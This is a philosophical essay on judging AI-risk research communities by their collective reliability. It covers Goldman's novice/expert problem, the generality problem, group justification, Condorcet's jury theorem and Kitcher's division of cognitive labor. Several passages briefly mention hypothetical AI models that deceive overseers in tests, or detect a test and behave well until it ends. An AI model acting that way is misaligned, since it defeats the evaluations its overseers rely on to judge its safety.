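# Judging Research Communities on AI Risk by Their Collective Reliability

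## Why judge a community when no one has a track record

Social reliabilism evaluates a group or institution by whether its way of reaching conclusions tends toward truth. It extends process reliabilism, a theory from epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief) that applies the same test to individuals' beliefs. The test matters for the dispute over advanced artificial intelligence because the usual ways of checking an expert work badly there. Some researchers expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, while others think the danger is negligible. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of being right about one.

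Experts disagree about AI risk about as widely as they could. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who regards it as effectively zero. In May 2023 many well-known scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then described the statement as a warning from "scientists and experts". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that this glossed over deep divisions among the experts.

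In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls the outsider's predicament the novice/2-expert problem. Novices have no opinions in the field that they could use to grade the experts, and no time to become experts before they must decide. Goldman lists five things they can go on: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of each expert's competence (including degrees and prizes), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Prizes don't help on AI, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, does not.

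Goldman's example of a usable track record is predicting eclipses. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. Nobody can earn trust this way by predicting human extinction, because no one would be left to see that they were right. People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI and learn who had been right, but too late to use the knowledge. The absence of a catastrophe so far gives the optimists little support, because the warnings mostly concern systems more capable than today's. A single estimate of, say, 10% is compatible with either outcome, so only a long series of estimates on many different events would show whether the things a person calls 10% likely happen about a tenth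 of the time.

Engineers in other dangerous fields have data to work from. Commercial aviation, for example, is designed for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and its engineers can reason from base rates and well-defined failure modes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that research on AI alignment (the problem of keeping highly capable systems' goals and behavior compatible with human values) has neither. Alignment researchers also cannot test to failure, as engineers might with a wing or a bridge cable, when the failure could be civilization-scale.

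*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) suggests that experts disagree about existential risk from AI largely because of claims that no outcome has yet tested. The study used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview program. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and searched for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots and forecasts another 25.7%. Current facts, which are easier to check, made up only 19.0% of the roots, although they were 38.6% of the premises in the arguments. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could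 recover from a serious failure. The sample is limited to one podcast's guests, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their beliefs.

### Process reliabilism and the single reasoner

People trust a thermometer because its readings generally match the temperature. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on a 20-degree day, but its reading is still no reason to believe anything about the weather. The philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer as an analogy for knowledge, and in 1979 Alvin Goldman built a theory of justified belief, process reliabilism, on similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory's central claim is that whether a belief is justified depends on the truth-ratio of the process that caused it, meaning the share of beliefs produced by that process that are true. The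 ratio need not be 1, but it must be well above one half. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not.

Two people can hold the same true belief when only one of them is justified in holding it. In a case from Richard Feldman, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert bird-watcher and a novice both see a pink-spotted flycatcher land on a branch, and both believe that it is one. The expert compares what he sees with what he remembers of the species, while the novice jumps to the conclusion out of excitement. Two people who predict an AI catastrophe, or two who dismiss the idea, could differ in the same way, and nobody could tell which one was justified from their answers alone, even once the outcome was known.

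A belief reached by argument is justified only if the premises are justified and the reasoning is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to give true conclusions from true premises. This matters for AI risk because nearly everything in the field depends on argument. Koçak and colleagues found a median of five premises per argument, and three-quarters of the conclusions they studied relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

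Reliabilism remains one of the leading theories of justification, as Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, but it has well-known problems. One that is especially awkward here is the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman gave its standard statement in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Suppose Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as visual experience of a maple tree in good light, and each of these produces true beliefs at its own rate. The choice makes little practical difference for Smith, since eyesight is reliable under most descriptions. For an AI risk reasoner, the choice largely determines whether the reasoning counts as reliable. Yampolskiy's argument compares permanent control of a superintelligence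 to a perpetual motion machine. It could be classed as a computer scientist reasoning about software, as an impossibility argument by analogy, or as a prediction of doom from a new technology, and these surely have very different records. LeCun's confidence that countermeasures will appear, as they have for earlier technologies, could be an expert's judgment of his own field or an extrapolation from cases that people survived.

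Reliability also changes over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so the truth-ratio of "believing the forecast" depends on the period measured, and AI has changed faster than meteorology. It is also tempting to use a process's own outputs as evidence that it is reliable. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who reads "full" on her gas gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way. Optimists and pessimists about AI catastrophe are in the same position if they test their judgments about it only against their other judgments about it.

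### From the reasoner to the community

Nobody works out the whole case about AI risk alone. People take premises from colleagues about how training works, what an experiment showed or how fast computing power will grow, and any faults in those premises carry over into their own reasoning. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that a listener who accepts an informant's unjustified belief ends up with an unjustified belief too, however carefully they listened. So even an assessment of one person soon has to include the people that person relies on.

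A research community is an institution, and philosophers already evaluate institutions by their reliability. They ask, for example, how often a trial system reaches accurate verdicts and whether a different procedure would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) treats this kind of evaluation as a separate branch of the subject, alongside the study of testimony and of when a group's belief counts as justified.

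AI risk research communities have no track record either, but they have features an outsider can observe, and other communities with the same features have worked on questions whose answers are now known. If independent replication tended to accompany true conclusions in those fields, its presence or absence in AI risk research is some evidence of reliability, so outsiders can use it as a proxy when there are no outcomes to score. This inference depends on how similar the fields are, and here the generality problem returns, since one could class AI risk research with academic science, safety engineering or political advocacy. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is skeptical about the strategy of judging the reliability of those who testify, but grants that the alternative, having novices try to settle the issue themselves, is extremely unpromising.

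Three features seem most worth assessing.

**Diversity of approaches.** This covers the spread of researchers over different methods and theories, and also the independence of their opinions. Goldman shows why independence matters with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose X believes some hypothesis H, and Y agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if

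Given that X believes H, Y is more likely to believe H if it is true than if it is false.

If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, a listener learns nothing more from Y's agreement. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, it would be rash to count a newcomer's probability of doom as a second opinion when they have simply adopted it from a senior colleague.

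To correct its errors, a community needs ways to find them. Navaie's examples of suitable norms include independent replication, adversarial challenge and preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses in advance. Unlike a bridge, an advanced AI system may hide unsafe behavior during a test, so the fault itself may cause the system to pass.

**Incentives.** Goldman worries less about a single expert paid by an interested party than about a bias across a whole discipline, because the other experts a novice might consult would share it. Practitioners competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, especially to outsiders. A field can also exclude the people most likely to notice what it misses. Both are current concerns in AI. One of the experts behind *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of a conference meant to bring AI safety and AI ethics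 together that "the safety groups have money and presence".

### Two questions about the same community

People often ask whether AI safety researchers are "right" without separating two questions. One is whether the community's belief about the size of the risk is likely to be true. The other is whether its research is likely to find a way to prevent the harm.

A community can misjudge the size of a risk but do useful work on it. A laboratory might overestimate the chance of catastrophe tenfold and still invent a monitoring technique that works, while a panel of forecasters might get the probability exactly right without producing a technique, since that isn't their job. For the same reason, the number of people working on an idea is a poor guide to how likely they think it is to be true. Philip Kitcher pointed out that a scientific community may do best to keep some of its members on the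 less promising of two methods. Similarly, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 2% may reasonably spend a career on it.

Sometimes a community's beliefs and its choice of what to research go wrong together. In the late nineteenth century, physicians had two hypotheses about what caused peptic ulcers, bacteria and acid. Early results favored acid, a consensus formed, and researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for a long time, though it was correct. The profession was then wrong about the cause and had largely stopped looking in the right place for the cure.

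In AI, the questions are hard to separate fully because the size of the risk depends partly on whether the research succeeds. Yampolskiy, for example, is pessimistic because he thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is an unsolvable problem. A safety researcher's estimate of the risk therefore includes a forecast of how well their own field will do, which they are unusually well informed about but far from neutral on.

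The three features matter in different ways for the two questions. Variety of method helps a search even if everyone has copied their risk estimate from the same person, but such copying is the main concern when judging the estimate.

### Who the communities are

For this dispute, the AI safety field is most usefully defined as the researchers and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, many of whom are concerned about loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose worries a 2016 paper turned into a list of technical problems. It also notes the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority.

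Critics of the AI safety field belong to several communities. AI ethics researchers study bias, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Many of them make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to improbable future disasters draws talent and money away from addressing harms that people, often marginalized people, suffer now. Safety researchers complain in return that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to act on. Skeptical machine learning researchers such as LeCun reject the safety field's account of how a catastrophe would happen. Skeptical forecasters mostly dispute how likely a catastrophe is. They include superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on questions that have resolved, though not on questions like this one. An ethics researcher can reject the safety field's priorities without sharing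 any of LeCun's confidence in the technology, and evidence that one group of critics reasons well is little evidence that the others do. Each group needs to answer the same questions about diversity, error correction and incentives as the safety field.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, which they favor, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts. Under the Catastrophic Conception, which they find in much of the field's own discussion, AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and work on bias, privacy and misinformation is marginal. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which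 excludes Bostrom's theoretical arguments, attempts to quantify the risk, and many governance proposals.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception because it explains why such different projects belong to one field. They also expect it to reduce harm better, since funders and policymakers would have to weigh each project on its merits. They address the concern that catastrophic risks would then get less attention, arguing that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if its merits justified it.

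Where we draw the field's boundary changes the verdict on its reliability, even before we look at the evidence. Under the Safety Conception, many of the critics count as members, so the field looks much more diverse even though nobody's work has changed. Under the Engineering Conception, most of the people who produce estimates of existential risk are outsiders, which leaves hardly any collective belief to assess. This section stays close to the Catastrophic Conception because it keeps those estimates within the field, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify a problem with it. Two papers may report similar experiments on present systems while only one presents its results as a contribution to controlling future ones. Researchers who make that link explicit will tend to be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. If belief in the danger is part of what makes someone a member, agreement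 among members that the danger is real is weak evidence for it.

In Field's survey of 111 experts, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. There were at most about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship program, so their exact average is unreliable. Still, a novice who asks "the experts" will hear near-unanimous concern or mild skepticism depending on whom they count. Safety researchers may worry because they have studied the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. Field found that the least concerned respondents knew AI safety concepts least well, but a correlation in a single survey is consistent with both explanations.

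## What makes a group's conclusions reliable

Goldman extended reliabilism from single thinkers to groups in stages. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he proposed judging social practices, such as a teaching method or a rule about courtroom evidence, by how far they move people toward the truth. He was interested in a practice's effect on "the aggregate level of knowledge of an entire community", and by knowledge he meant only true belief. He treated belief as a matter of degree, so if a claim is true, someone who is 90% sure of it is doing better than someone who is 60% sure.

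Dunn (2021), in *Group Epistemic Value*, retells Goldman's worked example, in which two groups of four people consider a true claim. Members of the first group have degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. Members of the second have 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.75, so the second group is doing better. If the figures instead described the same four people, in the same order, before and after their field adopted a new practice, the practice would be a success by Goldman's measure, even though the third person's degree of belief fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

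The average could be the score of a single group opinion merged from the four, or it could be a combination of the four people's individual scores. The results match here but often differ. Dunn imagines a warning system that leads nine creatures in ten to believe, correctly, that a predator is nearby, and another that leads only eight in ten to believe it. Merging first gives both groups the same belief and the same score, so Goldman needs to score individuals first. But individual scores miss how knowledge is spread across a group, which matters a great deal in research. Suppose two vaccine labs each have ten equally knowledgeable members, who specialize in ten different areas in one lab and all know the same things in the other. The scores are equal, though the first lab knows much more about vaccines.

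Comparing averages also gives odd results when groups differ in size. In Dunn's example, group A has a higher average than B, and C has a higher average than D, yet A and C combined average 73 while B and D combined average 74. Dunn therefore prefers totals and accepts the awkward consequence that a large enough group of people who know almost nothing will outscore a small group who are right about everything. Neither figure is much help to a novice deciding whom to believe about AI. Hiring a hundred beginners might lower a field's average and raise its total, but the novice wants to know how often the conclusions that reach them are true.

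Many AI risk researchers give intermediate probabilities, which are harder to score. A common method is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the average score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 of someone who says 50% about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dunn and another philosopher, Tang, objected that a process which gives only middling probabilities could then never count as highly reliable, even when the evidence supports middling probabilities. The main alternative is calibration, which checks whether the things a person calls 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Goldman had already pointed out that if 70% of a person's opinions are true, they can be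 perfectly calibrated by attaching 70% to every one of them. Similarly, a field whose members gave the same cautious number for every AI system might pass a calibration test without being able to tell a dangerous system from a safe one.

Goldman then turned to the institutions that shape what people believe. In *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (2010), he compared adversarial trials with inquisitorial ones, and traditional journalism with blogs. Comparing two systems takes less evidence than judging one alone. Nobody knows what fraction of claims about future AI are true, but researchers may still be able to show that a field that takes up outside criticism catches more mistakes than one that doesn't. The philosopher Helen Longino has proposed conditions that such criticism should meet. Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, whom Dunn cites, used a comparative standard to ask whether science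 would do better without peer review.

### When a whole group is justified

Goldman's 2014 theory, social process reliabilism, is about beliefs held by the group itself. He modeled it on the reliabilist account of argument, with the members' beliefs as the premises. A group's belief is justified if the members' beliefs are justified and the group has a conditionally reliable way of combining them into one collective belief, such as majority voting. Goldman added that, other things equal, a group is better justified in believing a claim when a larger share of its members justifiedly believe it and a smaller share justifiedly reject it.

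How a group combines its members' opinions can change its conclusion even if nobody changes their mind. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, discusses three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law requires both that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it. Two judges think it was valid, and two think the defendant broke it, but only one thinks both. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each requirement separately.

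An argument for AI catastrophe could divide a field in the same way. Suppose three researchers judge two premises, that AI will become far more capable than people and that nobody will learn to control it, and the conclusion holds only if both are true. Each judgment independently has a 60% chance of being correct. If both premises are true, the majority reaches the right conclusion 42% of the time by voting on each premise separately, but 30% of the time by voting on the conclusion. If both are false, voting on the conclusion does better, by 93% to 88%. A survey that asks experts only whether they expect a catastrophe therefore leans more toward "no" than one that asks about each premise.

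Jennifer Lackey argues against the idea that a group's belief becomes more justified as a larger share of its members justifiedly hold it. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes 99 prison guards who know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good evidence that only Alan is planning one, another third that only Bart is, and the rest that only Chris is. All 99 justifiedly believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each inmate, 66 guards justifiedly believe that he isn't. If the majority decides what the group justifiedly believes, the group justifiedly believes both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody is.

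This is a serious problem for the principle, because counting justified believers ignores their reasons, which may conflict. Lackey concludes that the guards as a group are not justified in believing that there is a plot. A reliabilist needn't go that far. They would ask how often a plot exists when every guard in a prison is convinced of one and they disagree only about the culprit. There might well be a plot in most such cases, and a warden who heard from all 99 guards and did nothing would be reckless.

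AI pessimists resemble the guards only to the extent that their scenarios exclude one another. Someone who expects a sudden takeover by an AI system and someone who expects a slow loss of human influence may be worried about different things, without having evidence against each other's scenarios. If each does have evidence that the other's scenario is impossible, their agreement on "catastrophe" counts for much less. Silva's *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief* (2017) gives a case where the evidence doesn't conflict. Three detectives have separate evidence pointing to the same thief. They tell each other only that their evidence strongly suggests a theft, but the team is still justified in believing that there was one.

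In another case that Silva adapts from Lackey, the detectives investigate for just ten minutes, and everything they find indicates that someone stole a painting. Five more minutes would have shown that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. All three are right about what their evidence supports, but it seems wrong to call the team's belief justified when they could so easily have checked. Lackey requires that a significant share of suitably placed members justifiedly believe the claim on grounds that fit together. To rule out such cases, Lackey also requires that the claim would remain sufficiently probable if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require.

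A reliabilist can answer part of this objection by classing the process as a ten-minute investigation, since such investigations presumably often go wrong. But if they were usually right, the reliabilist would have to call the belief justified, and Lackey still would not. Lackey's requirement seems the better guide for judging a research community. If a field neglects to run an easy replication, that counts against it, however many of its members believe the original result.

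Lackey uses another case against a rival to Goldman's theory, the view that a group's evidence is whatever its members jointly accept. She imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence on lung cancer and privately believes that the company has reason to print warnings, but that none of them would accept this on the company's behalf. On the rival view, the company could make itself justified in denying the danger just by refusing to accept inconvenient facts. Goldman's theory avoids this because it starts from what the members actually believe. The case also gives us a reason not to treat an AI company's official position as the opinion of its staff.

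In 2019 Dunn offered an alternative to Goldman's account that was still reliabilist, for reasons different from Lackey's. The simplest repair of that kind drops the requirement that each member be justified and scores the reliability of the whole process leading from the evidence to the group's belief. The case for this is that a large number of people who are each only slightly better than chance, and so not justified individually, can be extremely reliable together. (Philosophers use the name "independence thesis" for the general claim that individuals can reason well while their group reasons badly, and vice versa.) Silva argues against Lackey, on a related point, that a group may respond properly to evidence that its members handle badly as individuals. The guards are less of a paradox on the repaired view. Their votes contradict one another, so at least one must be wrong, and voting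 among people whose grounds conflict gets a lower score for it. The ten-minute detectives remain a problem, at least where careless inquiry happens to work.

Bernhard's *Can We Know?* (2015), following Melinda Fagan, distinguishes beliefs that a collective effort produces from beliefs that a group itself holds. A jury holds its verdict and has a procedure for reaching it, but the AI safety field has no procedure for adopting a probability of catastrophe. Instead, survey designers, journalists and officials each combine the opinions in their own way. This also makes the field's reliability harder to judge, because part of the process that needs scoring happens outside the field. Careful researchers' views could still be reported as a misleading "expert consensus" if a reporter quotes only the most alarmed or the most dismissive of them.

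### What agreement is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, worked out how a group can be more reliable than any of its members. Take eleven judges who answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and let them vote. The majority is right if at least six are. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

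C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. The total is about 75%. With 101 such judges it is about 98%, and as the number grows it approaches certainty. This is Condorcet's jury theorem.

The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. For most questions in an established science, we can safely assume that specialists are right more than half the time. Nobody has shown this for predictions of AI catastrophe, in either direction, so large numbers of experts on one side are weak evidence by themselves.

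Copying destroys the benefit of majority voting. If ten of the eleven judges copy the other one, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that judge alone. A bloc of six has the same effect because it decides every case. With a bloc of five and six independent judges, the majority is right about 62% of the time.

Most communities lie somewhere between full independence and pure copying. For averages of numerical estimates there is a simple formula for this middle ground. Suppose n people estimate some quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average, which measures how widely it scatters around the truth, is then the variance of one person's estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent people the multiplier would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

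m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With sixty people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number m is 60/18.7, or about 3.2, so the group carries about as much information as three independent people. Recruiting more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises m to 8.7. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to votes, but correlation makes votes much less reliable too. Sixty independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would produce a correct majority about 94% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties. Three would do so about 65% of the time.

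No one can calculate r, the correlation between people's errors, for opinions about AI catastrophe, because the errors can't be measured until the truth is known. Two researchers who both say 20% may have made the same mistake, or they may both have reasoned well. Outsiders can only look for likely causes of shared errors, such as the same reading, mentors or employer. Both sides probably have some of these. Much of the safety field's case goes back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and skeptics in machine learning may all be generalizing from the same systems. If r were 0.3, the ten or so safety researchers in Field's survey, most of whom came through one fellowship program, would count as fewer than three independent researchers.

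Opinions of unequal quality are also best combined by giving the better ones more weight. Goldman imagines a weather bureau with five forecasters who independently predict rain or no rain. Two of them are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the good forecasters alone. The best weighting is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two good forecasters when they agree, and otherwise lets the other three decide by majority.

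But the bureau can choose these weights only because it has records. Without records, it might follow a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time, so a plain vote would be safer. People who weight the experts in the AI dispute by reputation, eloquence or agreement with themselves take the same risk.

### Choosing between experts without records

A community could also be reliable without anyone having reason to think so. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a highly reliable clairvoyant who has never checked whether his hunches are right. When Norman has a hunch that the president is in New York, the simplest form of process reliabilism counts his belief as justified, which BonJour thought was plainly wrong. Beddor explains that reliabilists have several replies, but anyone deciding whether to take Norman's word still needs evidence that his hunches are reliable, and so far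 there is none.

Without records of correctly predicted catastrophes, anyone judging a research community on AI risk has to rely more on the other four kinds of evidence in Goldman's *Experts*, and some of these justify that reliance better than others.

The arguments about AI are plentiful and public, but many depend on technical premises that a novice can't assess. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other can't do the same, the novice has some indirect evidence about who is right. But this pattern is also evidence of who is better at debating, and the method doesn't help when the two sides never respond to each other.

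Third-party appraisals are only partly useful for judging a group's reliability. The top prizes don't separate the two camps. A distinguished career in machine learning shows competence on some premises, such as how training shapes a model's behavior, but hardly any on others, such as whether governments would respond in time.

A novice can still look for evidence of bias. An AI company has reasons to play down the danger, and an organization that raises money to reduce it has reasons to play it up. Knowing this helps a novice decide whose unsupported assurances to discount, but not which side is wrong, since a person with something to gain may still be correct.

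The numbers on each side are easy to find, but Goldman's condition on agreement, the one that the guru's followers fail, limits what they are worth. As a formula, Y's agreement with X about a hypothesis H is further evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false) > 1

The ratio also measures how strongly the agreement supports H, since by Bayes' theorem the listener should multiply the odds on H by it. Suppose that after hearing X the listener puts H at 50%, and that Y, working alone, would come to believe H 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 2, and Y's agreement raises the listener's probability to 67%. Now suppose that Y copies X half of the time and works alone the other half. Y would then agree with X 90% of the time if H is true and 70% if it is false, so the ratio falls to 1.29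 and the listener's probability rises only to 56%. If Y always copies X, the probability stays at 50%.

Partial deference weakens the evidence from agreement but doesn't eliminate it. To use the condition, a novice must know something about how Y came to agree, such as whether Y had separate evidence and would have felt free to dissent. These are mostly facts about the community, and a novice can sometimes learn them without understanding the science.

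Experts have some track record on nearer-term questions, such as how quickly AI systems would improve, because many of their predictions have now proved right or wrong. Those who predicted well have earned some trust about AI capabilities over the next few years. Whether that trust should extend to predictions about catastrophes depends on how similar the two kinds of prediction are.

### Which process to score

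A paper might report that an AI model deceived its overseers in a test, and warn that future models will do the same on a catastrophic scale. The process behind that warning could be described as "AI safety research", "peer-reviewed experiments", or "argument on forums", where its author first developed the idea. Critics can therefore class the warning with forum speculation, and supporters with laboratory science. This is the generality problem again, and it is probably the hardest objection to scoring communities, because people can pick whichever description gives the verdict they want.

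A field's measured reliability depends on which claims are grouped together. Suppose a field has made 100 claims that people can now check. Sixty came from experiments, and 80% of those were true. The other 40 came from forum arguments, and half of those were true. The field's overall rate of 68% understates the reliability of its experiments and overstates that of its forum arguments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the replies. Juan Comesaña argues that every theory of justification has this problem, since every theory must say what a belief is based on. Even if he is right, that doesn't help anyone choose a description. Erik Olsson looks to ordinary language. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people naming an object overwhelmingly choose a middle-level word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses were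 middle-level words. Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters reached them. Ordinary language could well settle the case of Smith and his maple tree, but it is unlikely to settle the AI case, because "research" and "speculation" are both ordinary words and the two sides disagree about which one applies.

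James Beebe's rule is the best reply for communities, though he designed it for individual minds. One starts with a broad type of process and divides it wherever that makes a statistical difference to how often the conclusions are true, until no such division remains. In the invented field, one would separate experiments from forum arguments. If replicated experiments were right 90% of the time and the rest 70%, one would separate those too. One would not divide papers by the day of the week they appeared, since that would make no difference to how often they were right.

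Dutant and Olsson object that the rule may fail to pick out one type, or may keep dividing until reliability is the same as truth, because a class containing a single true claim has a perfect record. People assessing communities can avoid the worst of this by dividing only on features they could observe before knowing whether a claim was true, and only where there are enough cases for a meaningful rate. They should also choose the features before seeing which side benefits.

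Outsiders can judge whether a group's process is reliable without finding the one correct description of it. In Goldman's example, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can't describe the technique in detail, but after watching her he can reasonably conclude that it is reliable. Predictions of AI catastrophe have no such track record, so an outsider has to borrow success rates from other fields and should try several descriptions of the process. If a warning looks weak both as a forum argument and as an extrapolation from experiments, it doesn't matter which description is right. When the verdict does depend on the description, the outsider doesn't yet know how reliable the process is and shouldn't claim to.

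It also helps to estimate the reliability of each step in an argument separately. Suppose experiments like the one on the deceptive model are right 90% of the time and, when they are, extrapolations from them to much more capable systems are right 60% of the time. Both steps are then right 54% of the time, and peer review of the experiment does not make the extrapolation more reliable.

After choosing which process to evaluate, we must also choose the situations in which to evaluate it. Beddor explains that reliabilists usually count successes and errors across some relevant range of situations, such as those close to the believer's own or those normal for the process. Vision is reliable in our world but would be unreliable in one full of mirages. A safety test might give the right answer about almost every current model but the wrong one about a model that detects the test and behaves well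 until it ends.

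## Mathematical models of how researchers divide their work

Combining opinions well does not help a community whose members all work on an approach that fails. Researchers also need to spread themselves over different approaches, and in most sciences nobody assigns them to one. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly with mathematical models, partly because processes that involve many people over long periods are hard to study by observation alone (O'Connor, *Modelling Scientific Communities*, 2023). The models are about whether a community's research will succeed, and are much less relevant to whether its estimate of a risk is accurate.

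*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) begins with an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that on the morning of April 23, 1787, the evidence favors phlogiston by 51 to 49, and that at noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches theories because of a change of two percentage points. A "philosopher-monarch" who could assign chemists to theories would keep some of them on each theory both before and after noon.

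Real scientists have sometimes provided this kind of insurance by being stubborn. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given what he knew.

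### The best split between two methods

Kitcher works out the best division of labor for a simpler case. Some chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can use either X-ray crystallography or guesswork with tinker-toy models. The chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it. For n people, one formula that Kitcher considers is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited people working on it, and k measures how quickly the chance of success approaches p as people join. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method will succeed, which simplifies the algebra, and that everyone can recognize a correct answer.

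Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1 for both methods, and the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for guesswork. One chemist alone brings a method to about a tenth of its ceiling, ten bring it to 63%, and all twenty bring it to 86%. If each chemist wants to use the method more likely to work, they all choose crystallography. The chance that anyone finds the structure is then 0.6(1 − e^(−2)), or 0.519.

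The twentieth crystallographer adds less than 0.01 to that figure. As the only person trying guesswork, the same chemist would add almost 0.03. With n people on crystallography and the rest on guesswork, the group's chance of success is

0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1(20 − n)))

This is largest when an extra person would add the same amount to either method, which means that the slopes of the two terms are equal:

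0.06e^(−0.1n) = 0.03e^(−0.1(20 − n))

Taking logarithms gives n = (2 + ln 2)/0.2, or about 13.5. In whole people, 13 on crystallography and 7 on guesswork is best, with a 0.5875 chance of success, though 14 and 6 is almost as good. Kitcher's general formula, for N researchers and ceilings p₁ and p₂, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Dividing the group helps only if kN is greater than ln p₁ − ln p₂, which is 0.69 in this example. Seven chemists should all do crystallography, but an eighth should try guesswork. A field therefore has less reason to diversify when it is small, when one method is far more promising than the other, or when adding people raises each method's chance of success only slowly.

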